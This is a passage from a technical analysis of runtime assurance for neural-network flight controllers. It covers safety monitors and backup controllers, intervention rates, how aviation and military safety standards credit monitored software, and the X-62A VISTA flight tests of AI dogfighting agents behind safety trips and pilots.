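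Training with a monitor can also produce a better controller. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that choose both a command and the time until their next update. Longer gaps between updates reduce communication. Removing the override and its penalty from training shortened the average gap from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a simulated pendulum and from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds on a quadrotor. The experiment didn't test the override and penalty separately, so it's unclear which of them helped.

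In another variant, the pendulum controller could not choose its update time, and the override acted on 80.6 percent of steps. The pendulum stayed upright mostly because of the backup, so the combined result greatly overstates how well the learned controller performs on its own.

### Repairing a controller from its interventions

If a controller triggers too many interventions, engineers can use the record of them to correct it. The Neural Simplex method does this by penalizing the commands the monitor rejected. In *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020) train the controller on safe trajectories while trying to change it as little as possible.

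They first explain why frequent interventions are expensive. Suppose a run lasts H steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the original controller is the best possible for the task. Then the extra cost that interventions cause is at most

ε₁H + ε₂(H − 1) + ε₃H(H − 1)/2,

where ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ are the probabilities of at least one, two and three interventions in a run. With 400 steps and a 1 percent chance of a single intervention, the bound is 4. If every run with one intervention has at least three, the bound jumps to 806. No run can cost more than about 400, so at that point the formula gives no useful limit, but it does show why repeated interventions are the ones to worry about.

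The simplest repair is to run the controller with its monitor, collect the resulting safe trajectories, and train the controller to imitate them. Zhou and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to reach the top of a hill below a speed limit. The original controller took 83.8 steps on average but arrived too fast. After the simple repair, it took 89.3 steps. Their own method adjusts the safe trajectories to resemble what the original controller would have done, while keeping them within the speed limit, and trains on those. The resulting controller took 84.9 steps, and the monitor never intervened in the test runs.

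In a second test, a simulated car trained to drive at 8 m/s hit a patch of ice on a roundabout. The backup had to return it to its lane within five seconds, using only an approximate model of the car.

| Controller on the icy roundabout | Average speed (m/s) | Lowest speed (m/s) | Average distance from middle of lane (m) | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no backup | 8.0 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 420 |
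| Original with backup | 7.1 | 1.2 | 0.81 | 454 |
| Simple repair | 7.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 440 |
| Minimal-change repair | 7.9 | 5.2 | 0.63 | 413 |

The backup kept the car safe but slowed it almost to a stop, and the minimal-change repair avoided most of that slowdown. Without the ice, the controller with the simple repair still steered inwards at the same place and briefly crossed the inner edge of the lane. The original controller had driven well in those conditions, so training had removed one kind of demand on the envelope but created another.

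Computing a safe command took an average of 0.39 seconds, 13 times the 0.03 seconds between commands. Unlike a simulator, a car can't pause while the backup calculates. One argument for repair is that the controller would then need the backup less often, but the backup would still be too slow the first time it was needed on a real road.

### When a better controller weakens its monitor

Retraining changes which demands occur as well as how many, so it can also change p, which is an average over those demands. Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, simulated the operational testing of a self-driving vehicle with a learned controller and a separate monitor that could trigger emergency action. They found that improving the controller could make the monitor less effective, and that a round of training could even make the vehicle less safe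 while making the controller's own behavior safer.

For example, suppose a controller makes 100 dangerous errors in 1,000 hours, and the monitor catches all but two. Retraining cuts the errors to 50, mainly by removing the blatant ones, which the monitor always caught. The monitor misses five of the remaining errors because they are subtle. The controller is now twice as safe on its own, but the vehicle has five accidents in 1,000 hours instead of two. In the accident formula, d fell by half and p rose from 2 to 10 percent.

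This should affect a monitor that checks height and descent rate less, since a dive towards the floor looks the same whichever network commanded it. The effect should be stronger for monitors that judge camera images or other road users, where errors can be subtle. For both kinds, a failure probability measured with one controller is weak evidence of the monitor's failure probability with another, unless testers staged demands across the whole envelope and weighted the difficult ones cautiously.

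### What different monitors cost

The choice of monitor also affects how often interventions happen. Hamilton and colleagues tested agents in the two-dimensional docking task, once with a switch and once with a filter. The agents had trained without a monitor but with a penalty for breaking limits. The switch intervened on 1.0 steps per run and the filter on 135. Without a monitor, these agents broke a limit on about 1.2 steps per run, so nearly all of the filter's interventions were nuisance interventions. The filter's corrections were small, averaging about a quarter of the largest thrust available on one axis.

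Agents that trained behind the filter, even with a penalty, relied on it more. With the filter on, they docked in 93 percent of runs, and it intervened on 199 of 512 steps. With it off, they docked in 80 percent of runs and broke a limit on 153 steps. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that a switch intervenes only at the last moment, so the agent explores more and learns where the limits are.

In simulations of vehicles following a leader, Miller and colleagues compared their learned switch with a method that computes every position the primary controller might reach and switches if any of them is unsafe. Neither method broke a safety limit in 100 randomized runs of each scenario, which is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 3 percent.

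| Scenario | Time on the primary controller, computed positions | Time on the primary controller, learned switch |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control on a straight road | 20% | 65% |
| Following a turning leader | 7% | 57% |
| Same, with an obstacle | 78% | 53% |
| Aircraft avoiding a leader and buildings | 48% | 89% |
| Four followers and an obstacle | 54% | 47% |

In a separate set of single runs, both conventional methods, one of them based on plain simulation, broke the separation limit in at least one variation of the cruise-control scenario, while the learned switch never did. The learned switch was also faster in the aircraft scenario, taking about 4 milliseconds per decision compared with about 190 for the computed positions.

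A vehicle can spend more time on its primary controller and still perform worse. When the goal was to follow a turning leader closely, the vehicle with the learned switch stayed further away on average, 177 units against 99. The share of time also does not give the number of demands, since a backup that flies for a tenth of a mission may have taken over once or a hundred times. *RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023), a tool for comparing switching methods, therefore records the number of switches separately, along with the time to collision and the distance from unsafe states. For the fourth premise, the number of switches is the figure closest to d.

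### Counting demands in flight

Advocates can answer that estimating the demand rate doesn't require a simulator, because the monitor records every intervention. This is a strong reply. Demands are far more common than accidents, and each ends in a recovery instead of a crash, so a modest flight program can count them. Three hundred hours without a demand would show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is below 0.01 an hour. Ten demands in 2,000 hours would also show this, with an upper limit of 0.0085.

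The count of demands covers only the conditions flown. A controller that makes 0.005 demands an hour on a training range might make one an hour in a low-level fight. With a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per demand, it would have an accident every 10,000 hours of that fighting, 100 times the target rate. A commander may well accept that rate in a war, but the program cannot present the peacetime figure as the wartime one.

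The monitor's log also omits any demand that the monitor fails to detect. If its altimeter reads 20 m too high, the log will show no intervention on a dive that ended 10 m below the minimum altitude. Testers therefore need to reconstruct each flight from independent measurements, such as ground radar, and look for demands that the monitor missed.

Retraining restarts the count of interventions, as it does the count of flight hours, because a small change in the reward can multiply the number of interventions. Ten aircraft, each flying 30 hours a month, could gather 300 hours a month on one version of the controller. That is practical if the developers release new versions slowly and if the first flights of each version take place where a failed recovery would not be fatal.

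Flight counts are also an easy check on the simulator. If the simulator predicts 0.01 demands an hour, testers should see about three in 300 hours. If they see ten or more, which would happen by chance about once in 900 such trials if the prediction were right, the simulator is almost certainly wrong about something that affects safety. If the numbers agree, the program has some reason to trust the simulated rate in similar conditions. For combat, the program still has to show that simulated opponents challenge the controller as much as real ones would.

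## What safety standards grant to a monitored controller

Before an aircraft enters service, an authority must accept the evidence for its safety, which it usually judges against published standards. Several standards require less rigor, meaning less analysis and testing of the software, for a function that has an independent safeguard. The standards differ on whether this reduction also covers the simulator used to train a controller.

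### The control categories of MIL-STD-882E

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), sets out how US military programs should find hazards and reduce risk. For hardware, engineers combine the severity of a possible accident with its probability. For software, they must instead consider severity and how much control the software has, because the failure probability of a single software function is hard to determine and historical data cannot supply it. The rating therefore does not depend on how often the monitor has to intervene (the demand rate), so a controller that needs its monitor every hour gets the same rating as one that needs it once in 10,000 hours.

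The standard rates severity on four levels. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill someone or cause a loss of at least $10 million, and critical if the loss is between $1 million and $10 million or the injuries are serious but not fatal or totally disabling. Combining severity with the software's control category gives a criticality index from 1, the most demanding, to 5:

| Control category | Meaning | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
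|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Nothing can safely detect a problem and intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Independent safety mechanisms have time to detect a problem and intervene | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | A "control entity" must complete each command, and redundant, independent mechanisms cover each hazardous condition | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | The software informs decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on operator action | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
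| 5. No safety impact | The software has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At index 1, the program must analyze the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and conduct in-depth safety testing. Index 2 drops the code analysis, and index 3 also drops the design analysis. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires neither analysis nor testing.

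An unmonitored neural network flying an aircraft is in category 1. With an independent monitor and a backup controller, it closely fits the description of category 2. This change lowers the required rigor only when the worst outcome is critical, where the index goes from 1 to 2. When the worst outcome is catastrophic, the index is 1 in both categories.

Few combat aircraft would benefit from the lower index. The loss of a $25 million uncrewed aircraft is catastrophic even if it falls in an empty desert. A $5 million drone over the same desert would qualify for the lower index, but not if it could fall on someone. The benefit is also small for a neural network, because the code that runs it is short and fairly easy to analyze, while the behavior that worries engineers comes from the trained weights.

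Category 3 would lower the index for a catastrophic outcome from 1 to 2, but it requires more than one monitor. Each hazard needs redundant, independent mechanisms with redundant sources of safety information. The Have Leash formation flight would have trouble meeting this requirement because its filter and envelope monitor share position reports. It is also debatable whether an automatic filter counts as the control entity that must complete each command.

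The monitor is also software that can take control of the aircraft, so for a catastrophic hazard it would normally have an index of 1 too. Adding it leaves the network's requirements unchanged and creates a second component with equally strict ones. It may still be the best way to reduce the actual risk, and its simplicity makes the required analysis feasible. In the standard's order of preference, a monitor is an "engineered feature", which ranks below eliminating the hazard or changing the design to reduce it. Narrowing the mission so that the hazard never arises therefore ranks above adding a monitor.

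### Ways around the matrix, and later editions

If a program can't complete the tasks for index 1, the program manager must record the software's contribution to risk as high, then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal risk assessment so that the responsible authority can accept a high risk. A user representative must formally agree before the authority accepts the risk. A military service can also approve its own version of the matrix.

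The argument for runtime assurance could have the most influence on the decision to accept risk. Nobody can analyze a large network's design as the standard expects, but a program can present its evidence about the monitor to the person who makes that decision. If that person agrees, the program may fly with a documented high risk, but the agreement does not establish that the missing work was unnecessary.

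The edition listed as current is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), which is MIL-STD-882E with Change 1, dated September 27. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a Pentagon briefing, DeLuca and Vega (2024) explain that the change carried out part of a plan to reduce civilian harm, which gives no reason to expect a different software matrix. They also report that a working group had identified 62 gaps in the standard and was considering whether to revise it or replace it with a non-government standard. In October 2024, an edition F was only a possibility.

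### Safety monitoring in DO-178C

Civil aviation gives a monitor more credit. DO-178C is the main standard for aircraft software, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to show compliance. Its five software levels range from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software whose failure would have no effect on safety. Rapita Systems, which sells software testing tools, counts 71 objectives required at level A, 69 at B, 62 at C and 26 at D. The difference between A and C is larger than these counts suggest, because level A also requires much more thorough testing of the logic in the code.

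The standard's safety-monitoring provision allows developers to reduce the level of a monitored function to the level that matches the loss of that function. There are three conditions:

1. The monitor's software must meet the level for the most severe failure of the function it guards.
2. The monitor must detect the faults it is meant to detect, under all necessary conditions.
3. The failure that causes the hazard must not also disable the monitor or the protective mechanism.

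Suppose a network controls an aircraft's flight path, and a wrong command could fly the aircraft into the ground. Without a monitor, the network's software must meet level A. If a monitor disconnects the network when it misbehaves, a backup then levels the wings and climbs, and losing the network this way is classed as a major failure, the network's software only has to meet level C. The monitor and backup must meet level A.

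A monitor can turn a wrong command into a missing one, but it can't prevent loss of the function, so the severity of that loss sets the minimum assurance level for the network. In close formation, a sudden switch to the backup might itself be hazardous, and the network would then need level B. If the network were the only thing keeping an unstable aircraft under control, losing it would be catastrophic, and the provision would give no credit for the monitor.

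The floor also makes the demand rate relevant again. Rapita Systems lists a maximum rate of one per 100,000 hours for a major failure. If the controller makes a demand on the backup every 100 hours and the backup flies the aircraft home, the aircraft loses the function 1,000 times as often as that limit allows. Civil aviation engineers normally apply such rates to hardware faults, not to design errors in software, and a two-second intervention may not count as a loss. But a program that classifies the loss as major is claiming that the loss will be rare.

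### Independent functions in ARP4754

Engineers apply DO-178C to software only after they have assigned an assurance level to each function of the aircraft. ARP4754, published by the engineering society SAE International, covers that earlier step. According to LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*, the severity of a failure determines the assurance level, the ARP4754 process allocates levels to subsystems, and the DO-178C objectives vary with the level.

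The process uses the idea of a functional failure set. *Assignment of Design Assurance Levels* (2008), a presentation at the FAA Software & AEH Conference, defines this as one member, or a specific group of members, whose abnormal behavior leads to a top-level failure. If a single function can cause a catastrophe alone, it needs level A. If two independent functions must both go wrong, as with a network and its monitor, ARP4754A (2010) offers two options:

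- One member meets level A. Each of the others meets the level for the worst effect its own errors could have alone, but never lower than C.
- Two members meet level B, and any others follow the same rule, again with C as the minimum.

For a learned controller, only the option with one member at level A is realistic. The monitor and backup would take level A, and the network would take level C or higher. The option with two members at level B would ease the work on the monitor, but the network would have to meet level B, which is harder than any of the work on the monitor. As in DO-178C, the network can need a level above the minimum, depending on the effect of losing it.

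Even if credit for a runtime monitor lowers a neural network to level C, the network may still be impossible to certify by conventional means. At that level, DO-178C expects developers to trace the code to detailed requirements, and nobody writes a requirement for each trained weight.

ARP4754A recognizes two kinds of independence. Two functions are independent if they rest on different requirements, so that one misunderstanding doesn't affect both. Their implementations are independent if developers built them differently enough that one programming or design error is unlikely to appear in both. A shared simulator can undermine independence between functions. If the network's training and the monitor's bounding model rely on the same faulty aerodynamic data, the seemingly separate components share an error, and the program would not be entitled to credit for independence.

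In a comment on a 2016 proposal, published by EASA, the European aviation safety agency, Airbus suggested that official guidance should mention credit for system architecture and refer to ARP4754A for assigning levels. Engineers using the later edition, ARP4754B, should check the options above against it, because the training company AFuzion lists changes to the assignment of levels among the main updates in its summary, *ARP4754A 🡢 ARP4754B*.

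### ASTM F3269, a standard for runtime assurance

The standards body ASTM International wrote a standard specifically for this kind of design, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. It calls the primary controller the "complex function", which can be any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aerospace assurance practices, including machine learning. This goes further than ARP4754A, because the function needs no minimum level. The assurance comes from four other parts:

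| Part | Job |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Cleans incoming data, checks that they are consistent, and reports their accuracy, precision, update rate and delay |
| Safety monitor | Watches the complex function, the aircraft or both, and selects exactly one source of commands |
| Switch | Passes on commands only from the selected source |
| Recovery function (the backup controller) | Keeps the aircraft within predefined bounds, using only checked data |

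In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the standard's second edition, which they helped write. Each of the four parts that guard a complex function needs the assurance level that the function itself would have needed, so if the function would have needed level A, all four parts need level A.

The designer must also calculate where the protection works. If D_RF,i is the set of conditions in which recovery function i can keep the aircraft safe, and D_M,j the set in which monitor j can detect misbehavior, the coverage is

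D_RTA = (D_RF,1 ∪ D_RF,2 ∪ …) ∩ (D_M,1 ∪ D_M,2 ∪ …).

The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what they have in common. Suppose engineers have proved that a pull-up works at speeds above 230 knots, and the monitor's terrain map covers only the test range. Flying at 200 knots over the range and flying at 300 knots beyond it are both outside the coverage. The designer must ensure that the aircraft uses the system only inside the coverage, and the standard does not apply outside it.

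The formula is safe only if engineers evaluate each recovery function against every limit at once. Otherwise, the earlier dive above another aircraft would count as covered because each hazard has its own recovery, even though neither maneuver avoids both hazards.

Other mandatory requirements match the assumptions of the safety theorems. The designer must account for all delays from the first sensor reading to the end of the recovery, a total of about 3.8 seconds in the floor example. Formal proofs can supply some of the timing figures. The head-on avoidance proof by Slagel and colleagues holds only if the time between checks is less than √(2D/A), or five seconds for a required separation D of 50 m and a sideways acceleration A of 4 m/s². The designer must also detect failures of the monitor and the other protective parts, and prevent harmful jolts when control switches between controllers.

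Under the standard, any violation of the predefined bounds is a system failure. In the VISTA flights, the load factor exceeded 4 g by fractions of a g, so a designer who had declared 4 g as the bound would have had to report a failure. The standard therefore distinguishes the bounds from the threshold at which the monitor acts, and recommends a margin between them.

The standard recommends, but does not require, several of the features that depend most on the primary controller. The designer should keep the false alarm rate acceptable, prevent rapid switching back and forth, and not use runtime assurance "as a substitute for poor complex function design". A poorly trained network behind an excellent monitor would go against this advice but could still comply with the standard.

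ASTM published the first edition of F3269 in 2017. It approved the current edition, F3269-21, in July 2021, published it that November, and lists it as active. The committee had uncrewed aircraft in mind, though the method may suit some crewed aircraft too.

The standard's recognition by regulators is less clear than that of DO-178C. According to the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed at the time for certifying commercial uncrewed aircraft with complex functions. An FAA software specialist contributed the standard's example of a machine-learning autopilot and other FAA staff supported the working group, but their participation doesn't commit the agency to accept a design. Nagarajan and colleagues expect each applicant to work with the certifying authority to define the system that needs protection. A military program has to persuade its own airworthiness authority, and the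 MIL-HDBK-516C study showed how it might try.

### Whether lower rigor permits a less credible simulator

Software rigor is about whether a program does what its requirements specify, while credibility is about whether a model matches the world closely enough for a particular use. The purpose of DO-178C, as quoted in a report that NASA prepared for the FAA, is to provide "guidelines for the production of software for airborne systems and equipment". A monitor could meet all 71 of the standard's objectives for level A and still intervene too late if its required trigger height came from an optimistic vehicle model.

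F3269 gives the best grounds for extending the credit to simulators. It allows a complex function with "no pedigree" and accepts industrial components whose source code only the supplier can see. A training simulator is part of a network's pedigree, much as design documents are part of a conventional program's. An authority that can accept a controller without knowing how its developers built it has little reason to insist on a validated training simulator. The standard is also intended to let designers upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Developers could then retrain the network in a simulator that did not exist when the authority approved the aircraft.

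DO-178C offers weaker support for relaxing the requirements on a training simulator when a monitor is present. Developers must qualify a software tool if its output becomes part of the aircraft's software and nobody verifies that output separately. The qualification requirements ease as the software level falls. If a training simulator counts as such a tool, a monitor that reduces the network from level A to level C also reduces the work needed to qualify the simulator. But qualification shows only that a tool works as specified, so a simulator that correctly implements an inaccurate model of the wing could pass.

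The main objection is that the standards don't mention training simulators in this context. None of F3269's numbered requirements concerns a simulator, so a designer can't cite one that excuses a poor simulator, and can only point out that the standard doesn't require a good one. That is enough for a safety claim about hazards the monitor covers, because the standard places no conditions on how the network learned. Hazards the monitor doesn't cover and performance in combat still need their own evidence.

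Engineers must also calculate the coverage, and they need a vehicle model to show where the pull-up keeps the aircraft safe. When the hazard is catastrophic, that work supports level A components. F3269 therefore allows an unexamined simulator for training but requires strong evidence about any simulation used to establish the envelope.

The recommendation on false alarms restores some of the credibility required of the training simulator. The designer should include an acceptable false-alarm rate in the aircraft's specification, and before flight tests only simulation can predict whether the network will meet it.

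MIL-STD-882E is the hardest standard to reconcile with the permissive reading. When the worst outcome is catastrophic, a controller with a single monitor stays at software criticality index 1, and the program must still conduct in-depth safety testing of the controller itself. Even index 4 requires some safety testing. For an air combat network, much of that testing will have to take place in simulation. The program must then justify its simulator for safety testing, which DoD Instruction 5000.61 treats as a separate use from training. If the program tests with its training simulator, that simulator becomes part of the safety evidence even though the aircraft has a monitor.

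## How test authorities have treated the argument

Officials make two separate decisions about an aircraft with a learned controller. A test center first permits particular flights, in airspace it controls and with crews who know the risks. An acquisition authority later accepts the system for use, and ordinary units then operate it for years, often near people who never agreed to take part in a test. In the United States, test centers have relied mainly on independent safeguards when making the first decision. The rules for operational testing, which inform the second, do not relax their requirements for simulation evidence when a system has such safeguards.

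### Flight termination on test ranges

Test ranges were flying unproven vehicles long before anyone trained a neural network to control one. A new rocket may contain a guidance fault that no analysis has found, so the range requires a flight termination system, which ends the flight on command by rupturing the propellant tanks or shutting down the engines. Before launch, safety staff draw limit lines around populated areas. During flight, they track the vehicle and calculate where its debris would land if the flight ended at that moment. If that point reaches a limit line, the safety officer ends the flight. On some newer rockets, a separate onboard computer makes this decision.

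This is a form of runtime assurance in which the backup destroys the vehicle. Because the backup doesn't have to fly, its bounding model can be simple. Suppose a vehicle in level flight at 5,000 m approaches the edge of the range at 200 m/s. A heavy fragment falls for about 32 seconds and travels at most 6.4 km forward. A light panel that sinks at 20 m/s stays in the air for 250 seconds, and a 30 m/s wind carries it 7.5 km. If the command takes three seconds to send and carry out, the vehicle covers another 600 m, so the safety officer has to act about 8 km before the edge. The calculation requires a list of fragments, a wind forecast and a time delay, but no information about the guidance software or the simulator used to develop it.

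The termination system itself needs strong evidence that it will work. US ranges have long used a reliability target of 0.999 with 95 percent confidence. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3,000 consecutive successful firings, so ranges rely instead on redundant parts, strict design rules and component tests. The model of the backup can still be wrong. On the first full flight of SpaceX's Starship, in April 2023, the termination charges fired but the vehicle stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds, apparently because its structure was stronger than the designers had assumed.

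Range safety protects people on the ground but allows the vehicle to be lost. That works for a cheap drone over an empty desert, but a crewed test aircraft needs a backup that keeps it flying. The Air Force had an aircraft with such a backup when DARPA wanted to move its dogfighting agents out of the simulator.

### From a simulated contest to a real F-16

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program began in 2019. It held the AlphaDogfight Trials to reduce the risk of the later flights, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. DARPA chose eight finalists, whose methods ranged from hand-written rules to end-to-end machine learning. The finalists practiced against one another's agents, expert human pilots and DARPA-supplied opponents, some of which behaved like cruise missiles. In August 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot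 in a simulator.

DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that the program skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft and went straight to the full-size X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, which saved a year or more. The Air Force had recently upgraded the X-62A so that software agents could fly it. The aircraft can also imitate the handling of others, such as the uncrewed MQ-20.

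By skipping the smaller aircraft, the program lost a cheap opportunity to compare simulation with flight, although the comparison would have been imperfect because a scaled-down aircraft has different aerodynamics. The decision also shows how much the program relied on the X-62A's safeguards, since an agent that misbehaved on its first flight would do so in a full-size fighter with people on board.

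Agents flew the X-62A on 12 flights between December 1 and 16, 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Two programs shared the aircraft, and both used simulated opponents. The laboratory's own agents fought beyond visual range, while DARPA's agents, from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, flew dogfights. Engineers could switch agents on board in minutes, and in several cases pilots completed tests for both programs within hours of each other.

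The first flights used simulated opponents, which removed the most obvious hazard of a dogfight, a collision with the other aircraft. This is a common way to make a first flight safer, but it limits the evidence, because the flights compared only the simulated F-16, and not the simulated opponent, with a real aircraft.

### The safeguards on the X-62A

The aircraft's safety trips, which Hobbs and colleagues classify as a switching form of runtime assurance, could turn off an agent and return control to the safety pilot. An official from the laboratory's program said the design of the trip system was key to faster testing. His team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues".

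The safety pilots could also disengage the agent themselves. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), an Air Force account of the program, reports that the authorities had historically prohibited machine learning in such roles because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. On the X-62A, the safety pilots supplied that control. This is the clearest public sign that a US test authority accepted an independent safeguard in place of proof about a neural network.

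Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Air Force Test Pilot School, likewise said that the aircraft's safety features were instrumental in allowing the team "to take elevated technical risk" with the agents, according to The Debrief. The team was therefore allowed to use a controller that the school itself considered risky.

Besides relying on the trips and the pilots for safety, the team required the agents to follow the same training rules as Air Force crews in practice fights. These rules set limits such as how close two aircraft may come. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) quotes a Department of Defense statement saying that the team developed new methods to train and test agents for compliance "in advance of formal verification methods". The tests covered flight envelope protection, avoidance of the ground and other aircraft,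 weapons engagement zones, and clear avenues of fire, meaning that no friendly aircraft is in the line of a shot.

A monitor can use geometry to check for a clear avenue of fire, which is part of the judgment about whether to shoot. If it has the positions of friendly aircraft, it can block a shot when one of them lies within a few degrees of the gun's direction. It still can't determine whether the aircraft in front is an enemy.

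Johns Hopkins APL reports that its engineers built the training rules and safety protocols into the software framework around the agents, then monitored them in software before flight to find possible problems. For the planned "Have Leash" formation flight, Hobbs and colleagues also required the team to evaluate every scenario in simulation first.

The permission to fly therefore rested partly on simulation, but the safeguards reduced how accurate the simulation had to be. If it wrongly predicted that an agent would behave, the likely result was a safety trip and a wasted test point. A simulator that catches most bad agents is very useful for this purpose, even if it is far from good enough to show that an agent would be safe without the safeguards.

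### What differed between simulation and flight

DARPA's program manager, Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, said the December flights had no major issues but showed "some differences compared to simulation-based results". He considered this normal when moving from virtual to live flight. DARPA's account does not describe the differences.

*Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, states that simulation and flight did not match one-to-one. In early tests, pilots noticed that the agent closed on its target too aggressively when preparing to shoot its gun, which made engagements difficult in live flight. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance from the target. The engineers added the rule as a constraint in training, and the company reports immediate improvements in precision and safety at later tests.

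The pilots' rule resembles the barrier conditions that safety filters use. Suppose the rule limits the closing speed in meters per second to a tenth of the range in meters. An agent 600 m behind its target may close at up to 60 m/s, and at 300 m it may close at only 30 m/s. At the highest permitted speed, the range halves every 6.9 seconds and never reaches zero. In the barrier condition, h is the range and α(h) is h/10.

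The company says the engineers put the constraint into the agent's training. Training can make a policy follow a rule nearly always, whereas a monitor enforces the rule on every command. Using training seems reasonable for a habit that mainly spoiled gun shots. But if the rule were the main protection against a collision, the safety claim would again depend on what the agent had learned in its simulator.

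The example also shows a kind of simulator error that wind-tunnel data would not reveal. The training had apparently left out something that experienced pilots know about a manageable approach, and the company doesn't attribute the aggressive approach to faulty aerodynamics. The team learned of the omission because pilots were in the aircraft. An uncrewed test would have recorded the same approach, but perhaps nobody would have objected to it.

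Engineers sometimes revised the flight control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Kohler reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. At that rate, no single version of an agent could fly enough hours to provide statistical evidence about it. The safeguards could accumulate enough hours if they stayed the same while the agents changed. Kohler doesn't separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them.

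The team could tolerate frequent software changes because a monitor and a pilot served as safeguards, but it still considered those changes "flight-critical."

### The dogfights of September 2023

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against a human-piloted F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes these flights as the first in-air tests of AI algorithms flying an F-16 against a human-piloted one within visual range. The team started with defensive maneuvers, moved to offensive ones, and finished with nose-to-nose engagements in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

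If that figure was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. Suppose a safety pilot took 0.3 seconds to react and the aircraft took another 0.5 seconds to respond. In the remaining third of a second, a sideways acceleration of 50 m/s² would move the aircraft about 3 m. The safety pilot could therefore have done little to prevent a collision by then. Protection had to come earlier, from the planned geometry of the engagement, the slow progression from easier maneuvers and the agent's own compliance with the training rules. The other pilot was a further safeguard.

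In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that a person can supervise an AI in combat, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose", because even the best pilot needs a few tenths of a second to act. The same delay limits a safety pilot in a test, but the test team could make up for it by planning each engagement, which is impossible in combat.

The public results are favorable but limited. Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights, and Valpiani said that there were no violations of the training rules during the campaign. FLYING Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* concluded from this that the AI flew just as safely as a human pilot. The evidence cannot support that conclusion, because even if none of the 21 flights contained a violation, the true violation rate could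 be as high as one flight in eight, at 95 percent confidence.

A statement about the pilots' switch also doesn't cover the automatic trips. Estimating how often an agent calls on its safeguards requires the number of trips and of near approaches to a limit for each version of the agent. Neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop gives those numbers. With them, one could also have checked the simulator's predicted demand rate against the flights.

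The evidence about fighting ability is even weaker. When DefenseScoop published its report, the department had not told it whether the agents beat the human pilot. Kendall said in December 2023 that in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but he did not say whether he meant simulated or live engagements. The X-62A campaign therefore gave the public good evidence that a test team can fly learned agents safely, but much less evidence that agents trained this way would win.

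### Later flights behind safeguards

The Test Pilot School has since used the X-62A to study the transfer from simulation to flight directly. In the Have Remy project, its students worked with Lockheed Martin on agents that evade missiles. Aerospace America reports that the team wanted to find out whether its method allowed the agents to move from simulation to real flight, and that all of its members agreed that it did. According to Lockheed Martin's account in The Aviationist (2026), engineers developed, debugged and tested updates in hours and sent them to the aircraft in the field, confident that the system "would perform as expected". The company uses the term "real-to-sim transfer" for feeding lessons from live flights back into the AI software.

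Quick feedback of this kind should make a simulator more credible in the conditions that the aircraft has flown, but it can do little to make the missile model more credible. The missiles were presumably simulated, since nobody would fire a real one at a crewed test aircraft, so the flights could show whether the F-16 turned as the simulator predicted but not whether a real missile would have missed it. The people who judged the method successful had also developed it.

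In 2025, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* listed real-world sensors among the gaps in the X-62A's realism. That December, RTX announced that its Raytheon business would equip the aircraft with a radar under an Air Force contract. An agent that has to find its opponent by radar will encounter errors and lost tracks, so its training simulator will have to reproduce them. The same paper describes DARPA's next air combat program, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, as research on several agents fighting together with incomplete information.

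The safety filter flights of September 2024 examined the monitoring half of the architecture. The dogfights had paired learned agents with trips and safety pilots. Singletary and colleagues paired a more sophisticated monitor with a human pilot, although an AI pilot can fly the X-62A on its own. A test pilot is a good choice for the first tests of a monitor because he can deliberately push against a limit and stop when asked. A learned agent might push against the same limit in ways that wouldn't occur to him.

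Collins Aerospace and Boeing flight-tested a collision-avoidance network in a project described by Cofer. Runtime assurance software chose between the network's route and a conventional backup's, and some tests used a deliberately defective network. Training can't justify the use of a defective network, so any safety argument for such a test has to rest on the monitor, the backup and the planned distance between the aircraft. Seeding defects is therefore an excellent way to test the argument for runtime assurance, although the defects that developers think of may be easier to catch than the ones they miss.

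### Why permission to test does not carry over

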